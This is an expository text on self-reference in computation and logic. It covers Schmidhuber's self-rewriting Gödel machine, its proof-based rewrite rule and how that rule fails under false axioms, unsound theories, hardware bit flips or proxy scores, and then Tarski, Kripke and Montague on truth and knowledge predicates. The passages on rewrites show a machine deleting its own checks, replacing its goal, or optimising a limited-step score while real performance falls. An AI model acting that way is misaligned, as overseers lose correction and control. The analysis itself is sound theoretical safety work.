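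Even so, the machine cannot use such a description to write out its full state at step 1001, because that would again need n bits. It can only deduce particular facts, such as the value of the counter in bits 1 to 8. Schmidhuber's machine can deduce some values that it cannot read directly. For example, it may be able to work out where the instruction pointer was at a certain time by analysing the code that was running. Other values may be impossible to deduce. If the machine receives inputs, its initial text and rules no longer determine its later states, and a complete record of the inputs may eventually outgrow the memory.

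A Turing machine's tape is unlimited, so it always has room for a copy of what the machine has written so far. The limit on storage therefore comes from finite memory, not from self-reference.

### Having the code without knowing the outcome

Even with unlimited memory, a program could not determine everything about its own future. No program can decide in general whether programs halt, and having its own text doesn't help. For any procedure H meant to decide this, the recursion theorem gives a program that uses its complete text to run H on itself and then does the opposite of H's answer, so H fails on that program.

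The argument extends beyond halting to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as giving the output 0 on every input. No procedure can always decide whether a program has such a property. This is Rice's theorem, and Yanofsky proves it by contradiction. Suppose such a procedure exists. Let A be a program that has the property and B a program that lacks it, and let f(x) be B if x has the property and A if it doesn't. The recursion theorem gives a program e that behaves like f(e). If e has the property, it behaves like B, which lacks it, and if e lacks the property, it behaves like A, which has it. Both cases are contradictions, so the procedure cannot exist.

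Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a given character, which Higuchi notes is easy to decide. For the properties it does cover, the theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't rule out proofs about individual programs. For example, anyone who understands the Python line above can prove that it prints 31 characters and stops.

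Schmidhuber argued that Rice's theorem is not a problem for the Gödel machine, because the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. The machine also ignores any rewrite it cannot prove useful. This is a good answer to the worry about undecidability, but running a program for a million steps to learn what it does in them is of little use when the answer is needed beforehand.

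A program can't predict its own later steps by simulating itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a program that simulates its own text for a fixed number of steps. The mathematician Nigel Cutland called this program "introspection". Without the limit, the program would never get past the simulation, because the simulated copy would begin by simulating itself, and so on. Even with the limit, the simulation always lags behind the program running it, so looking ahead requires a shortcut like the induction proof for the counter.

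Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) used the recursion theorem in *The Self-Improvement Problem* to prove that no procedure always halts and accepts exactly the rewrites that improve a program. A bounded version of the question, with a fixed limit on the number of steps, is decidable.

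## The Gödel machine's language for its own hardware and memory

A Gödel machine uses a description of itself to decide whether to rewrite itself. Its initial program, p(1), has two parts that take turns running on the same hardware. The problem solver reads inputs and produces outputs, and may perform poorly at first. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. Schmidhuber supplied a language for these proofs that can describe any part of the machine at any time, along with axioms about the hardware, the environment and the goal.

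### The machine as a changing string

At step t the machine's state s(t) is a string of bits, and Env(t) is the state of everything outside the machine. A fixed function F, built into the hardware, gives the next state:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), Env(t))

For a Turing machine, F is the table of instructions. The designer knows F completely but may know very little about Env(t), so the next state can still be uncertain.

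Some stretches of s have names. The variable time holds the number of the current step, x the latest input, y the output, and p the software. The proof search has three more variables. Of these, proof holds the proof in progress, switchprog holds the candidate program that would carry out a rewrite, and switchbit is a bit that starts at 0. Software can in principle write to all of these variables except time and x, which the hardware controls.

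The alphabet has symbols for logic, arithmetic and probability (including E, for an average weighted by probability), and for parts of the machine's state. For example, s_{7:88}(5555) stands for bits 7 to 88 of the state at step 5555. This expression names a string, so it is neither true nor false by itself. Joining it to another string with an equals sign makes a formula, which can be true or false.

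### Six groups of axioms

Hardware axioms describe F. Schmidhuber's example concerns the instruction pointer, which occupies bits 1 to 64. Bit 65 signals whether the machine should jump elsewhere in its code:

∀t ∀n: [n < 2^58 ∧ n > 0 ∧ t > 1 ∧ t < T ∧ string2num(s_{1:64}(t)) = n ∧ s_{65}(t) = '0'] → string2num(s_{1:64}(t+1)) = n + 64

The opening ∀t ∀n makes the axiom apply to every step t and every number n that meet the conditions in square brackets. T is the machine's last step. The function string2num turns a string of bits into a number so that 64 can be added to it. The last two conditions are that the pointer holds n at step t and that there is no jump. The part after the arrow is the conclusion that at step t+1 the pointer has moved on by 64 bits, the length of one instruction.

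Suppose the pointer is at 6400 at step 50 and bit 65 is 0. By the axiom, the pointer is then at 6464 at step 51. Deriving its position at step 52 also requires the value of bit 65 at step 51, which depends on the program. Predictions therefore combine hardware axioms with the program's text.

The example does not cover the change from step 1 to step 2, and it covers only a 64th of the addresses that a 64-bit pointer can hold. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) instead uses a pointer that goes up by 1, with an axiom that covers every value except 0 and the largest. A missing axiom cannot produce a false theorem, but it can prevent a proof, so other axioms have to fill these gaps. In particular, the machine needs an axiom stating that a bit keeps its value unless an instruction writes to it. Otherwise it could not prove that its own code will survive until the next step.

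Reward axioms assign values to certain inputs and costs to instructions and outputs. They also define the total. If r(t) is the reward at step t and R(t₁,t₂) is the total from t₁ to t₂, then for t₁ < t₂

R(t₁,t₂) = r(t₁) + R(t₁+1,t₂)

Applying this twice turns R(5,7) into r(5) + r(6) + R(7,7), and a further axiom, R(t,t) = r(t), finishes the calculation.

Environment axioms restrict how inputs can depend on earlier outputs. They may assume only that inputs follow some computable probability distribution, or they may be strong enough to predict every input completely.

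The group that Schmidhuber called uncertainty axioms contains the standard mathematics: arithmetic, calculus, probability, statistics and the handling of strings. Together with the environment axioms it makes theorems like the following possible. Suppose bits 5 to 9 of the state are 01011, bits 40 to 44 of the input are 00000, and the machine has more than 15,597 steps to live. Then there is a step t within the next 15,597 for which

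P_μ(x_{17:22}(t) = '011011' | s(t₁)) > 998/1000

where t₁ is the present step and μ is the assumed distribution. This is a stronger claim than it may seem. If the pattern were certain to arrive but equally likely to do so at each of the steps, the theorem would be false, because no single step would have a probability anywhere near 0.998.

Initial-state axioms give the contents of all or part of memory at step 1, such as s_{7:9}(1) = '010'. The machine can produce them with the same technique that lets a program print its own code.

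Finally, utility axioms define the goal. A typical one is the expected sum of rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(time) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

The 2003 paper ended the sum at the expected lifetime instead of at T, as the 2009 paper does, and this gives a different answer. Suppose a new machine earns 1 at every step and is equally likely to last 10 steps or 1,000. Its expected total is 505. If the sum stops at the expected lifetime of 505 steps, the total is either 10 or 505, with an average of 257.5.

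### How the machine writes a proof

The proof searcher does not try out proofs directly. It tries out short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. They can do ordinary calculations in their own working storage, but only six instructions affect the proof, switchprog or switchbit:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| get-axiom(n) | adds axiom n to the proof |
| apply-rule(k, m, n) | applies inference rule k to theorems m and n and adds the result |
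| delete-theorem(m) | removes theorem m to free memory |
| set-switchprog(m, n) | copies bits m to n of the working storage into switchprog |
| state2theorem(m, n) | adds the current contents of bits m to n of the state as a theorem |
| check() | starts the rewrite if the last theorem justifies it |

A technique might use get-axiom to add A and then A → B, and apply-rule to add B by modus ponens. If a rule doesn't fit the theorems, the machine interrupts the technique. No instruction can add a line that doesn't follow from the rules, so the finished proof needs no checking. But delete-theorem can remove the premises and leave the conclusion, which then can't be rechecked from what remains in memory. The guarantee that the conclusion follows from the rules depends on the instructions having worked correctly when they added it.

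The searcher divides its time among techniques according to their length. In phase i, a technique of l bits gets 2^(i−l) steps, provided l is at most i. A 20-bit technique that needs 1,000 steps therefore finishes in phase 30, when it gets 1,024. By the end of that phase, the searcher may have run about two billion steps across all techniques. Schmidhuber proved that this search is as fast as the best technique up to a constant factor, but here that factor is about two million.

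The method can find a very long proof far sooner than a search through all proofs in order of length, because a short technique with a loop can write it.

### The target theorem

The machine rewrites itself only after proving a target theorem, a formula of the form

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)]

The sign ⊕ means "with this bit replaced". The left side is the utility of the state at step t₁ with switchbit set to 1, which causes switchprog to run. The right side is the utility of the same state with switchbit set to 0, which lets the current program continue.

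An ordinary "if" would not work here, because in classical logic an implication with a false condition is true whatever its conclusion. In a predictable environment, switchbit has only one real value at t₁. If that value is 0, then "if the bit is 1, the utility is a million" and "if the bit is 1, the utility is zero" are both true. The ⊕ notation avoids this by applying u to two different strings, and u has a value for each whether or not the machine ever reaches that state.

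The theorem refers to a future step because acting on a proof takes time. When a technique calls check(), the machine tests whether the last theorem in the proof has the right form and whether enough time is left before t₁. If so, it sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to switchprog.

A proof must therefore include a prediction about the machine's own memory. Schmidhuber suggested first proving that at t₁ switchprog will hold a particular string, such as 011010, and that p will still be p(1), without predicting the value of switchbit. The next step is to prove that any such state satisfies the target theorem, which then follows by modus ponens.

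Suppose the current program earns 1 unit every 10 steps, and switchprog would take 1,000 steps to install a program that earns 1 unit every 5 steps. With a million steps left, keeping the current program earns 100,000 units and switching earns 199,800. With 1,500 steps left, keeping it earns 150 units and switching earns only 100, so switching is no longer worthwhile.

The proof only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one. That makes small, urgent rewrites easier to justify than complete ones. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It doesn't have to find the best route to prove that it should set off now.

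Once it has control, switchprog can rewrite anything except the parts that belong to the hardware. It may replace the axioms, or delete the proof searcher if all the reward comes from pressing a lever as fast as possible. It may also replace the utility function, but only if doing so is better according to the old function.

### What the optimality theorem covers

By Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem, a rewrite that follows a proof of the target theorem has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. This holds for any utility function the language can express, assuming the axioms are consistent. So although the machine compares only one candidate program with the current one, it does not settle for a small improvement when waiting for a larger one would have higher utility.

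The argument depends on the right side of the target theorem, which is the utility of continuing with the current program. That program would keep searching, so this utility already includes the effect of every rewrite the search would lead to.

In the example with a million steps left, suppose that the candidate would delete the proof searcher, which would otherwise take another 100,000 steps to find and install a program that earns 1 unit per step. Waiting would then earn 10,000 units during the search and 900,000 afterward, compared with 199,800 from switching now. The target theorem is therefore false, even though the candidate is almost twice as good as the current program.

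"Globally optimal" means optimal among the alternatives that this particular searcher would find in its remaining time. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself, and Schmidhuber noted that for some environments and utility functions no target theorem is provable. Moser and colleagues show that when success means halting with output 1, any fixed rule that accepts only proved improvements misses infinitely many real ones. Confirming an improvement requires knowing that the old program fails, which may mean that it never halts, and no theory proves all true statements of that kind.

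Schmidhuber also discussed a relaxed target theorem with ≥ in place of >, so that the machine rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite won't make things worse. In both versions, a proof has to take account of all later rewrites that the present one affects. This is difficult because the machine must reason about what its successors will do with their own proofs. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) showed that simple approaches to this run into problems of self-reference.

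### When consistency is enough

The proof of the optimality theorem assumes that a consistent theory could not prove that switching was the best choice if it were not. Zhang and colleagues restate the theorem with the same assumption, and write that consistency makes the proven comparison of utilities true. But a consistent theory can prove false statements. Moser and colleagues describe the Gödel machine as relying on a sound proof system, which is a stronger requirement than consistency.

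The simplest way for this to go wrong is for the axioms about the machine to be false. In the example with 1,500 steps left, suppose an engineer has written that the new program takes 10 steps to install, when it takes 1,000. The axioms are consistent, and they imply that the new program would earn 298 units and the old one 150, so the machine switches and earns only 100.

Suppose instead that the axioms about the hardware, the environment and the rewards are true and are enough to calculate both utilities exactly. Then the optimality theorem requires only that the theory be consistent. If switching were not better, the theory could prove that it was not by calculating the utilities, and a consistent theory cannot also prove that it was. The calculation may be too long to carry out, but the argument only requires that the proof exist.

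Moser and colleagues give conditions under which such a calculation is always possible. The possible actions and observations must be finite in number, the number of rounds must be fixed, and each of the program's decisions must have a time limit. The probabilities and rewards must be computable fractions. The utility is then a finite sum over possible histories. With two possible observations per round, 20 rounds give about a million histories, and 300 rounds give more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

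If probabilities or rewards can be any computable real numbers, a program can approximate the two utilities to any precision but may never determine whether they are equal. Consistency is still almost enough to rule out false target theorems. If switching is worse by any amount, a close enough approximation shows this, so the theory can prove it and, if consistent, can't prove the target theorem. A consistent theory could therefore prove a false target theorem only when the two utilities are exactly equal, in which case the rewrite does no harm. The relaxed target theorem allows ties, so a consistent theory can't prove it when it is false.

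Unlimited lifetimes are more dangerous. Suppose a machine's axioms consist of the "self-hating theory" (PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent) and true statements about its hardware and surroundings. Its ordinary work will earn a total of 10, whichever program it runs. At step t₁ only, it can give up this income for a wager that pays 1,000 if another machine, which checks PA proofs one after another, ever finds a proof of 0 = 1.

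The theory proves that the other machine will find a proof, so it proves that accepting the wager is worth 1,000. The target theorem follows, and the machine gives up its income. But if PA is consistent, the other machine never finds one, and the wager is worth nothing. The machine's axioms are then also consistent, so the optimality theorem's assumption holds but its conclusion is false.

This mistake would be impossible if the wager could pay out only within the first 10^12 steps, because the theory could reproduce the other machine's run up to that point.

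A theory is 1-consistent if it proves no false claims that something will eventually happen. 1-consistency also rules out the mistaken wager, but it is not enough for every utility function. A 1-consistent theory can still prove a false claim that something will eventually stop for good, such as the claim that a new program will make only finitely many mistakes. The optimality theorem is correct for all utility functions if it assumes soundness instead of consistency, but a designer can't confirm soundness by looking for contradictions.

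A designer could avoid the problem by replacing the real goal with a score that only counts a limited number of steps. Moser and colleagues show the risk with a series of programs for, say, ten tasks. The first program solves all ten, but too slowly for the time limit. Each later program speeds up one slow task enough to meet the limit and gives up on another. After five rewrites, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the program eventually solves has fallen from 10 to 5, even though every comparison of scores was correct.

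### Turning memory into theorems

Most proofs about the machine start from the axioms and derive what memory will contain. The instruction state2theorem takes a shortcut by reading memory and adding the result to the proof. Schmidhuber's example is a call to state2theorem(6,9) at step 7770000, which might add the theorem

s_{6:9}(7775555) = '1001'

The machine accepts this without deriving it from the initial state, because the computation has already shown it to be true. The machine usually has no alternative for inputs, since the axioms rarely determine what the environment will send. The instruction is also useful for the machine's own results, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

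The time label in the theorem is 5,555 steps later than the call. During those steps, the instruction checks whether it can safely read the bits and reads the clock, which keeps advancing in the meantime. If bits 6 to 9 can't change during the call, any label within that interval is correct, so the instruction doesn't need to read the bits at one exact step. The theorem also stays true if the bits have changed by step 8000000, because the label limits it to what they held at step 7775555.

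Many parts of memory change during a call. The instruction pointer changes at almost every step, including the steps of the reading routine. The routine also tracks its progress in variables that would change while it read them. On the machine from the opening task, which has a counter in bits 1 to 8, even the call in Schmidhuber's example would fail, because bits 6 to 8 are the counter's three fastest-changing bits.

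Schmidhuber's main remedy is to have state2theorem refuse such requests. Before reading, it uses a fixed procedure to check whether the rest of its own code might change the bits in question. If so, the call has no effect. If the problem solver also runs during the call, the check would have to exclude any bits it might write. Inputs are easier to handle because x changes only after a program requests a new input.

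A second remedy is for the hardware to copy fast-changing variables into a reserved area every c steps. Each copy must stay in place long enough to be read, so if a reading takes 5,555 steps, c must be larger than that. With c = 10,000, the hardware could copy the counter at step 7,770,000 and leave the copy alone until step 7,780,000. A call in between gives a theorem about the copy, and a hardware axiom linking the copy to the original turns it into a theorem about the counter at step 7,770,000. The counter's value at that step should be 10001111, or 143, the remainder when 7,769,999 is divided by 256.

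Calculating the remainder is a third way to learn the value, and it requires no reading. Schmidhuber compared the limits of self-observation to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since in both cases measuring something can disturb it. The comparison is fairly loose, because here the value is definite even when the machine lacks the information to deduce it.

### When memory contradicts the axioms

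If the machine can both derive a value and observe it, the two results have to agree. Real hardware occasionally makes mistakes. Suppose that according to the axioms bits 6 to 9 will hold 1001 at step 7775555, but a stray particle has flipped bit 9, so that state2theorem reads 1000. Let A be the formula s_9(7775555) = '1', and let B be any formula at all. The machine can now write the following proof:

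1. A (derived from the axioms)
2. ¬A (from the observation)
3. A → (¬A → B) (a law of classical logic)
4. ¬A → B (modus ponens, from 1 and 3)
5. B (modus ponens, from 2 and 4)

B can be a target theorem for a switchprog that erases the whole memory. Every line of the proof obeys the rules, so if B has a suitable deadline, check() accepts it and the machine runs the switchprog. The searcher could find such a proof without looking for contradictions, because it tries short techniques early and a contradiction allows a short proof of any target theorem.

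The original axioms are still consistent, since they correctly describe a machine without the fault. The contradiction appears only when the machine adds what it observed. The optimality theorem's assumption that the axioms are consistent therefore still holds, but it does not protect the machine. The searcher clears the proof before it tries each new technique, which removes the contradictory lines but leaves the bit flipped. Until the bit is corrected, another technique can read it and produce the same contradiction with a later time label.

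To speed up the search, Schmidhuber suggested that the axioms could let the machine accept certain marked inputs as theorems, so that a teacher can supply useful results. He warned that such help may be dangerous. A single wrong theorem could have the same effect as the flipped bit.

All physical hardware makes errors, so Schmidhuber suggested that the axioms give the probability of each possible next state instead of a single certain one. The machine would then prove, for example, that bit 9 will hold 1 with probability 0.999999. Reading a 0 would be surprising but would not contradict that result. Schmidhuber noted that using probabilities this way avoids certain consistency problems.

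This blocks the five-line proof, because line 1 is no longer available. It also weakens predictions over many steps. If each step has a one in 10^15 chance of error, the chance of completing 10^15 steps without one is only about 37%. A processor that performs a billion steps per second completes that many in under twelve days, so a theorem about the machine's code next month would have to allow for a probable error.

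Errors can also affect proofs. In ASCII, the common code for text, the signs < and > differ by a single bit. If the machine stored its theorems this way, one flipped bit could turn a correct theorem that switching is worse into a target theorem. The machine would then act on it, because check() tests only the form of the last theorem and the time remaining. Schmidhuber wrote that the mechanism for verifying proofs would also have to allow for uncertainty, but he did not give a design for such a mechanism.

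## Truth and knowledge: which principles can be held together

A Gödel machine can rely on its target theorems, whatever its utility function, if its theory is sound. To state that its theory is sound, the machine must be able to express "the sentence with code x is true". Arithmetic can define provability but not truth.

### The liar sentence and Tarski's theorem

Suppose a theory that contains Q has a formula T(x) for "x is the code of a true sentence". The least one would expect is that, for every sentence φ, the theory proves

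T(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ

For example, "2 + 2 = 4" is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4. Logicians call these equivalences T-sentences. Together they lead to a contradiction:

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L for which the theory proves L ↔ ¬T(⌜L⌝).
2. The T-sentence for L is T(⌜L⌝) ↔ L.
3. Lines 1 and 2 imply T(⌜L⌝) ↔ ¬T(⌜L⌝).
4. In classical logic no statement is equivalent to its own negation, so the theory is inconsistent.

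L is the liar sentence. *Axiomatic Truth Theories and Reflection Principles* (De Coster, 2021) traces the result to a 1933 paper by Alfred Tarski. Applied to arithmetic, it means that no arithmetical formula picks out exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic. Some formula does pick out the codes of the provable ones, so provability and truth cannot coincide.

The argument requires four things: codes for sentences, the diagonal lemma, classical logic, and a T-sentence for every sentence. A theory that can describe programs necessarily has the first two. Self-reference is not a problem by itself, as Serény argues in *Gödel, Tarski, Church, and the Liar*. For example, an English sentence can correctly state how many words it contains.

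A machine that can refer to its own memory doesn't even need the diagonal lemma. If it writes ~ for "not" and uses 8 bits per character, the following sentence has 18 characters and takes up 144 bits:

`~T(s801:944(1001))`

A sentence can state that the string in bits 801 to 944 at step 1001 is not true. If the machine has stored that very sentence in those bits at that step, it is a liar sentence. If the bits instead hold a true equation of the same length, the sentence is just false.

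Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) uses examples of this kind to argue that no inspection of a sentence's form can show whether it is paradoxical. Suppose Jones's only assertion about Watergate is that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false. This normally creates no paradox. But suppose Nixon asserts that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly divided between true and false. Then Jones's assertion is true if and only if it is false.

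### Levels of truth

Tarski's remedy was to apply T only to sentences that don't contain T. The liar sentence contains T, so it has no T-sentence and line 2 is missing. Adding the remaining T-sentences to PA is safe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005), the resulting theory proves nothing about numbers that PA doesn't already prove. For each arithmetical sentence A, the theory proves that either A or ¬A is true, but it is too weak to prove the single statement that this holds for all such sentences.

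A stronger theory has general axioms about how the truth of a sentence depends on its parts. For all arithmetical sentences A and B, ¬A is true if and only if A is not true, A ∧ B is true if and only if both A and B are, and similarly for the other logical symbols. If induction also covers formulas that contain T, this theory proves that every theorem of PA is true, by induction on the length of the proof, because PA's axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. Since 0 = 1 is not true, PA does not prove it, so the stronger theory proves that PA is consistent. Without the extra induction, it cannot even prove that all of PA's axioms are true.

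A program can therefore prove that PA is sound, but only in a theory stronger than PA. It needs a second truth predicate, T₂, to discuss the truth of sentences that contain T, a third for sentences that contain T₂, and so on.

Kripke objected that speakers often cannot assign levels to what they say. Suppose Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's assertion, so each would need a higher level than the other. Yet we can often easily work out who is right. If Dean has said anything else about Watergate that is true, Nixon's assertion is false. If, in addition, all Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are false, Dean's is true. Two programs that check each other's output would have the same problem with levels.

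### Truth for sentences of limited complexity

PA can define truth for some of its own sentences without any new symbols. The simplest case is equations between particular numbers. A more useful case is sentences of the form "some number passes this finite check", such as "program e halts on input x". Q proves all the true sentences of this kind and none of the false ones, so PA can define truth for them as provability in Q, and it proves the corresponding T-sentences.

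The diagonal lemma still applies to this predicate, but it only gives Q's counterpart of the true but unprovable sentence G. This counterpart is the statement that no number passes a certain check, so it is not one of the sentences the predicate was meant for, and it has no T-sentence.

One can measure the complexity of a sentence by counting its alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all". The claim that a program never halts needs one block of "for all". The claim that it will make only finitely many mistakes needs two blocks, because it means there is a time such that for all later times it makes none. For any fixed number of blocks, PA can define a truth predicate for all sentences with at most that many. No single formula works for every number of blocks, because that would contradict Tarski's theorem.

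This restriction barely limits a practical program. Claims with a fixed time limit are at the bottom of the scale, and most useful claims about what a program will eventually do need only a few blocks of quantifiers. However, a program could state that its whole theory is sound only if it had a truth predicate for sentences of every complexity.

### Kripke's partial truth

Kripke proposed a single truth predicate for all sentences, including those that contain it. The predicate is true of some sentences, false of others and undefined for the rest, which are neither true nor false. Compound sentences follow Kleene's rules. For example, "A or B" is true if either part is true, even if the other is undefined, and ¬A is undefined whenever A is.

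Kripke built the predicate in stages. At stage 0, T is undefined for every sentence. At each later stage, T is true of the sentences that were true at the previous stage and false of those that were false. The table shows the first three stages for six sentences, with a dash for "undefined":

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2 + 2 = 4 | true | true | true |
| B: T(⌜A⌝) | – | true | true |
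| C: ¬T(⌜B⌝) | – | – | false |
| D: B ∨ L | – | true | true |
| H: T(⌜H⌝) | – | – | – |
| L: ¬T(⌜L⌝) | – | – | – |

A sentence keeps its truth value once it has one, because later stages only fill gaps in T. Some sentences get a value only after all the finite stages, such as the claim that A is true, "A is true" is true, and so on without end. Eventually the process reaches a stage that adds nothing new, because there are only so many sentences to add. From then on, T(⌜φ⌝) always has the same status as φ, whether true, false or undefined, so the language contains its own truth predicate.

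Kripke calls the sentences that receive a value grounded. Dean's and Nixon's assertions are grounded when the facts settle them, and nobody has to assign them levels in advance. Neither L nor H ever receives a value, although H, which is equivalent to its own truth, is not paradoxical.

Within the language, "L is not true" is ¬T(⌜L⌝), which is undefined just as L is. Stating correctly that L lacks a truth value requires a richer language, so the levels haven't entirely disappeared. A program also could not carry out the construction, since stage 0 already assigns a truth value to every sentence of arithmetic.

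### Two theories with a single truth predicate

A program that reasons by proof needs axioms for its truth predicate. An obvious idea is to keep as many T-sentences as possible and drop only those that cause a contradiction. Vann McGee showed in 1992 that this can be done in uncountably many ways, and that some of them prove falsehoods about numbers. To see how, let A be "PA is inconsistent", and use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence S such that

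S ↔ (T(⌜S⌝) ↔ A)

The T-sentence for S is T(⌜S⌝) ↔ S. Replacing S on the right gives T(⌜S⌝) ↔ (T(⌜S⌝) ↔ A), which is logically equivalent to A. So accepting this one T-sentence amounts to accepting that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, accepting it produces no contradiction, just as in the self-hating theory.

General principles are a better starting point. Two natural ones are that ¬A is true if and only if A is not true, and that "A is true" is true if and only if A is true. They conflict when applied to L, which is equivalent to "L is not true". If L is true, then "L is not true" is also true. By the first principle, "L is true" is then not true, so by the second, L is not true. The same steps in reverse show that if L is not true, then L is true.

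The Friedman–Sheard theory (FS), which Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard published in 1987, keeps the principle about negation. Instead of T-sentences, it has two rules: after proving φ, one may infer T(⌜φ⌝), and after proving T(⌜φ⌝), one may infer φ. These rules apply only to theorems, so one cannot use them to infer L from the assumption that L is true.

For some property, FS proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, but also that some number lacks it. The self-hating theory has the same defect, but in FS it affects only sentences that contain T, and all the theorems of pure arithmetic are correct. A program could therefore rely on what FS proves about whether another program halts, but not on everything it proves about truth.

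The Kripke–Feferman theory (KF), which Solomon Feferman developed from Kripke's construction, keeps the other principle and drops the one about negation. It proves that L and ¬L are either both true or both untrue. Some versions add an axiom that no sentence and its negation are both true. These versions prove that L is not true. That statement is equivalent to L, so they also prove L, despite proving that it is not true.

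This looks worse than the defect of FS, but KF is a much stronger theory. FS can reproduce every finite level of Tarski's hierarchy (T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on), and KF can also reproduce levels far beyond those.

### Knowledge as a predicate

Knowledge satisfies only half of the T-sentences. Whatever a machine knows is true, but many truths are unknown to it. If K(⌜φ⌝) means "the machine knows φ", the half that remains is

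K(⌜φ⌝) → φ

This principle is called factivity. Since the liar argument used both halves, factivity may look safe. But Richard Montague showed in 1963 that it leads to a contradiction together with a modest rule, that after proving φ one may infer K(⌜φ⌝):

1. M ↔ ¬K(⌜M⌝) (diagonal lemma)
2. K(⌜M⌝) → M (factivity)
3. ¬K(⌜M⌝) (if the machine knew M, then M would be true by line 2, and so by line 1 the machine would not know it)
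4. M (from 1 and 3)
5. K(⌜M⌝) (by the rule, since line 4 is a theorem)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. *A Paradox Remains* (Petzolt, 2008) states the theorem in a form that requires only Q. PA's provability predicate obeys Montague's rule, so if PA is consistent, PA cannot prove factivity for provability.

An earlier result, published by David Kaplan and Montague in 1960, does not need the rule. It assumes that the machine's knowledge is factive, that the machine knows each case of factivity, and that it knows whatever PA can derive from a sentence it knows. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence κ equivalent to K(⌜¬κ⌝). If κ holds, the machine knows ¬κ, so ¬κ holds by factivity. PA can therefore derive ¬κ from a single case of factivity. The machine knows that case, so it knows ¬κ. Since K(⌜¬κ⌝) is equivalent to κ, κ also holds, which contradicts ¬κ.

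One response is again to use levels, with a series of predicates K₁, K₂ and so on. Gorbow (2025), in *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, objects that this is hard to justify philosophically and rules out useful kinds of self-reference, such as the definition of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it and knows that it is common knowledge. Gorbow uses the diagonal lemma to make this self-referential definition precise.

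Gorbow's own solution is to express factivity with a truth predicate:

∀x (K(x) → T(x))

where x ranges over codes of sentences and T obeys the rules of FS. Line 2 of Montague's argument then becomes K(⌜M⌝) → T(⌜M⌝). To reach line 3, one would have to go from T(⌜M⌝) to M. FS allows this only when T(⌜M⌝) is a theorem, and in Montague's argument it depends on the assumption that the machine knows M. Gorbow proves that the resulting theory is consistent. It still implies the original form of factivity for many sentences, including all those of arithmetic. But because it contains FS, it also has the defect of FS.

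This seems a good trade-off for a program that mainly needs to trust its knowledge of arithmetic. Adding further predicates still requires care. Petzolt warns that combining the theories of two such notions, for example necessity and a priori knowledge, often produces a contradiction even when each theory is consistent by itself.

### Knowledge as an operator

The other common response is to treat knowledge as an operator, which attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does. Knowledge of φ is then written Kφ instead of K(⌜φ⌝). The diagonal lemma applies to formulas with a free variable for a number, such as "the machine doesn't know the sentence with code y". If K is an operator and y stands for a number, ¬Ky is ungrammatical, just as "not 7" is. The lemma therefore doesn't yield Montague's sentence M.

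Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, sets out the standard theory of this kind, epistemic arithmetic. It adds four principles to PA:

- the machine knows every truth of logic
- if it knows φ → ψ and φ, it knows ψ
- Kφ → φ
- Kφ → KKφ

The theory also has axioms stating that the machine knows PA and these four principles. So the theory has factivity, and the machine knows whatever the theory proves. This combination was contradictory when knowledge was expressed as a predicate.

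We can check that this theory is consistent by erasing every K from any proof in it. Factivity and the fourth principle both become φ → φ, and all the other axioms become theorems of PA. A contradiction in epistemic arithmetic would therefore become a contradiction in PA.

The success of such a crude translation also suggests that the theory assumes little. It does not rule out a machine that knows every truth of arithmetic, although no program could know them all.

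The operator is also less expressive. "Everything the machine knows is true" is a statement about all sentences, but an operator can only provide a separate axiom Kφ → φ for each sentence. It cannot express "the machine knows the sentence in bits 801 to 944" either, because this identifies a sentence by its location without stating it. A program that reads theorems from memory or receives them from another program would often need to make such claims.

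A truth operator would be pointless. De Coster quotes Gottlob Frege's remark that "it is true that I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "I smell the scent of violets". A truth predicate, however, lets us generalise, as in "every sentence of the form 'p or not p' is true".

The two approaches can be combined. Gorbow discusses an idea of Kripke's in which K remains an operator but T is a predicate, so that K T(x) means "the machine knows that x is true". This makes general claims about the machine's knowledge possible again, and only the truth predicate has to be protected from paradox. Koellner similarly extends epistemic arithmetic with a truth predicate that has levels, to express "the machine knows that everything this theory proves is true".

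Making K an operator rather than a predicate does not by itself prevent the paradox, however. Grim's *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* (1993) describes languages with variables that stand for sentences. Each formula has another sentence as its code, so an operator attached to the code can express something about the formula. If the language also has a symbol for applying a formula to its own code, the diagonal lemma holds for operators too, and the paradox returns. Grim concludes that the paradox depends on how much the language can express, not on whether K is grammatically a predicate or an operator.

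### A machine that knows its own code

A machine's knowledge of its own program can have the same effect. Here, a machine is a program that lists sentences, and it "knows" the ones it lists. A machine is truthful if it knows nothing false, so one that lists nothing is truthful and one that lists every sentence is not. A machine that lists the theorems of PA is truthful, assuming PA is sound, but it does not know that it is truthful.

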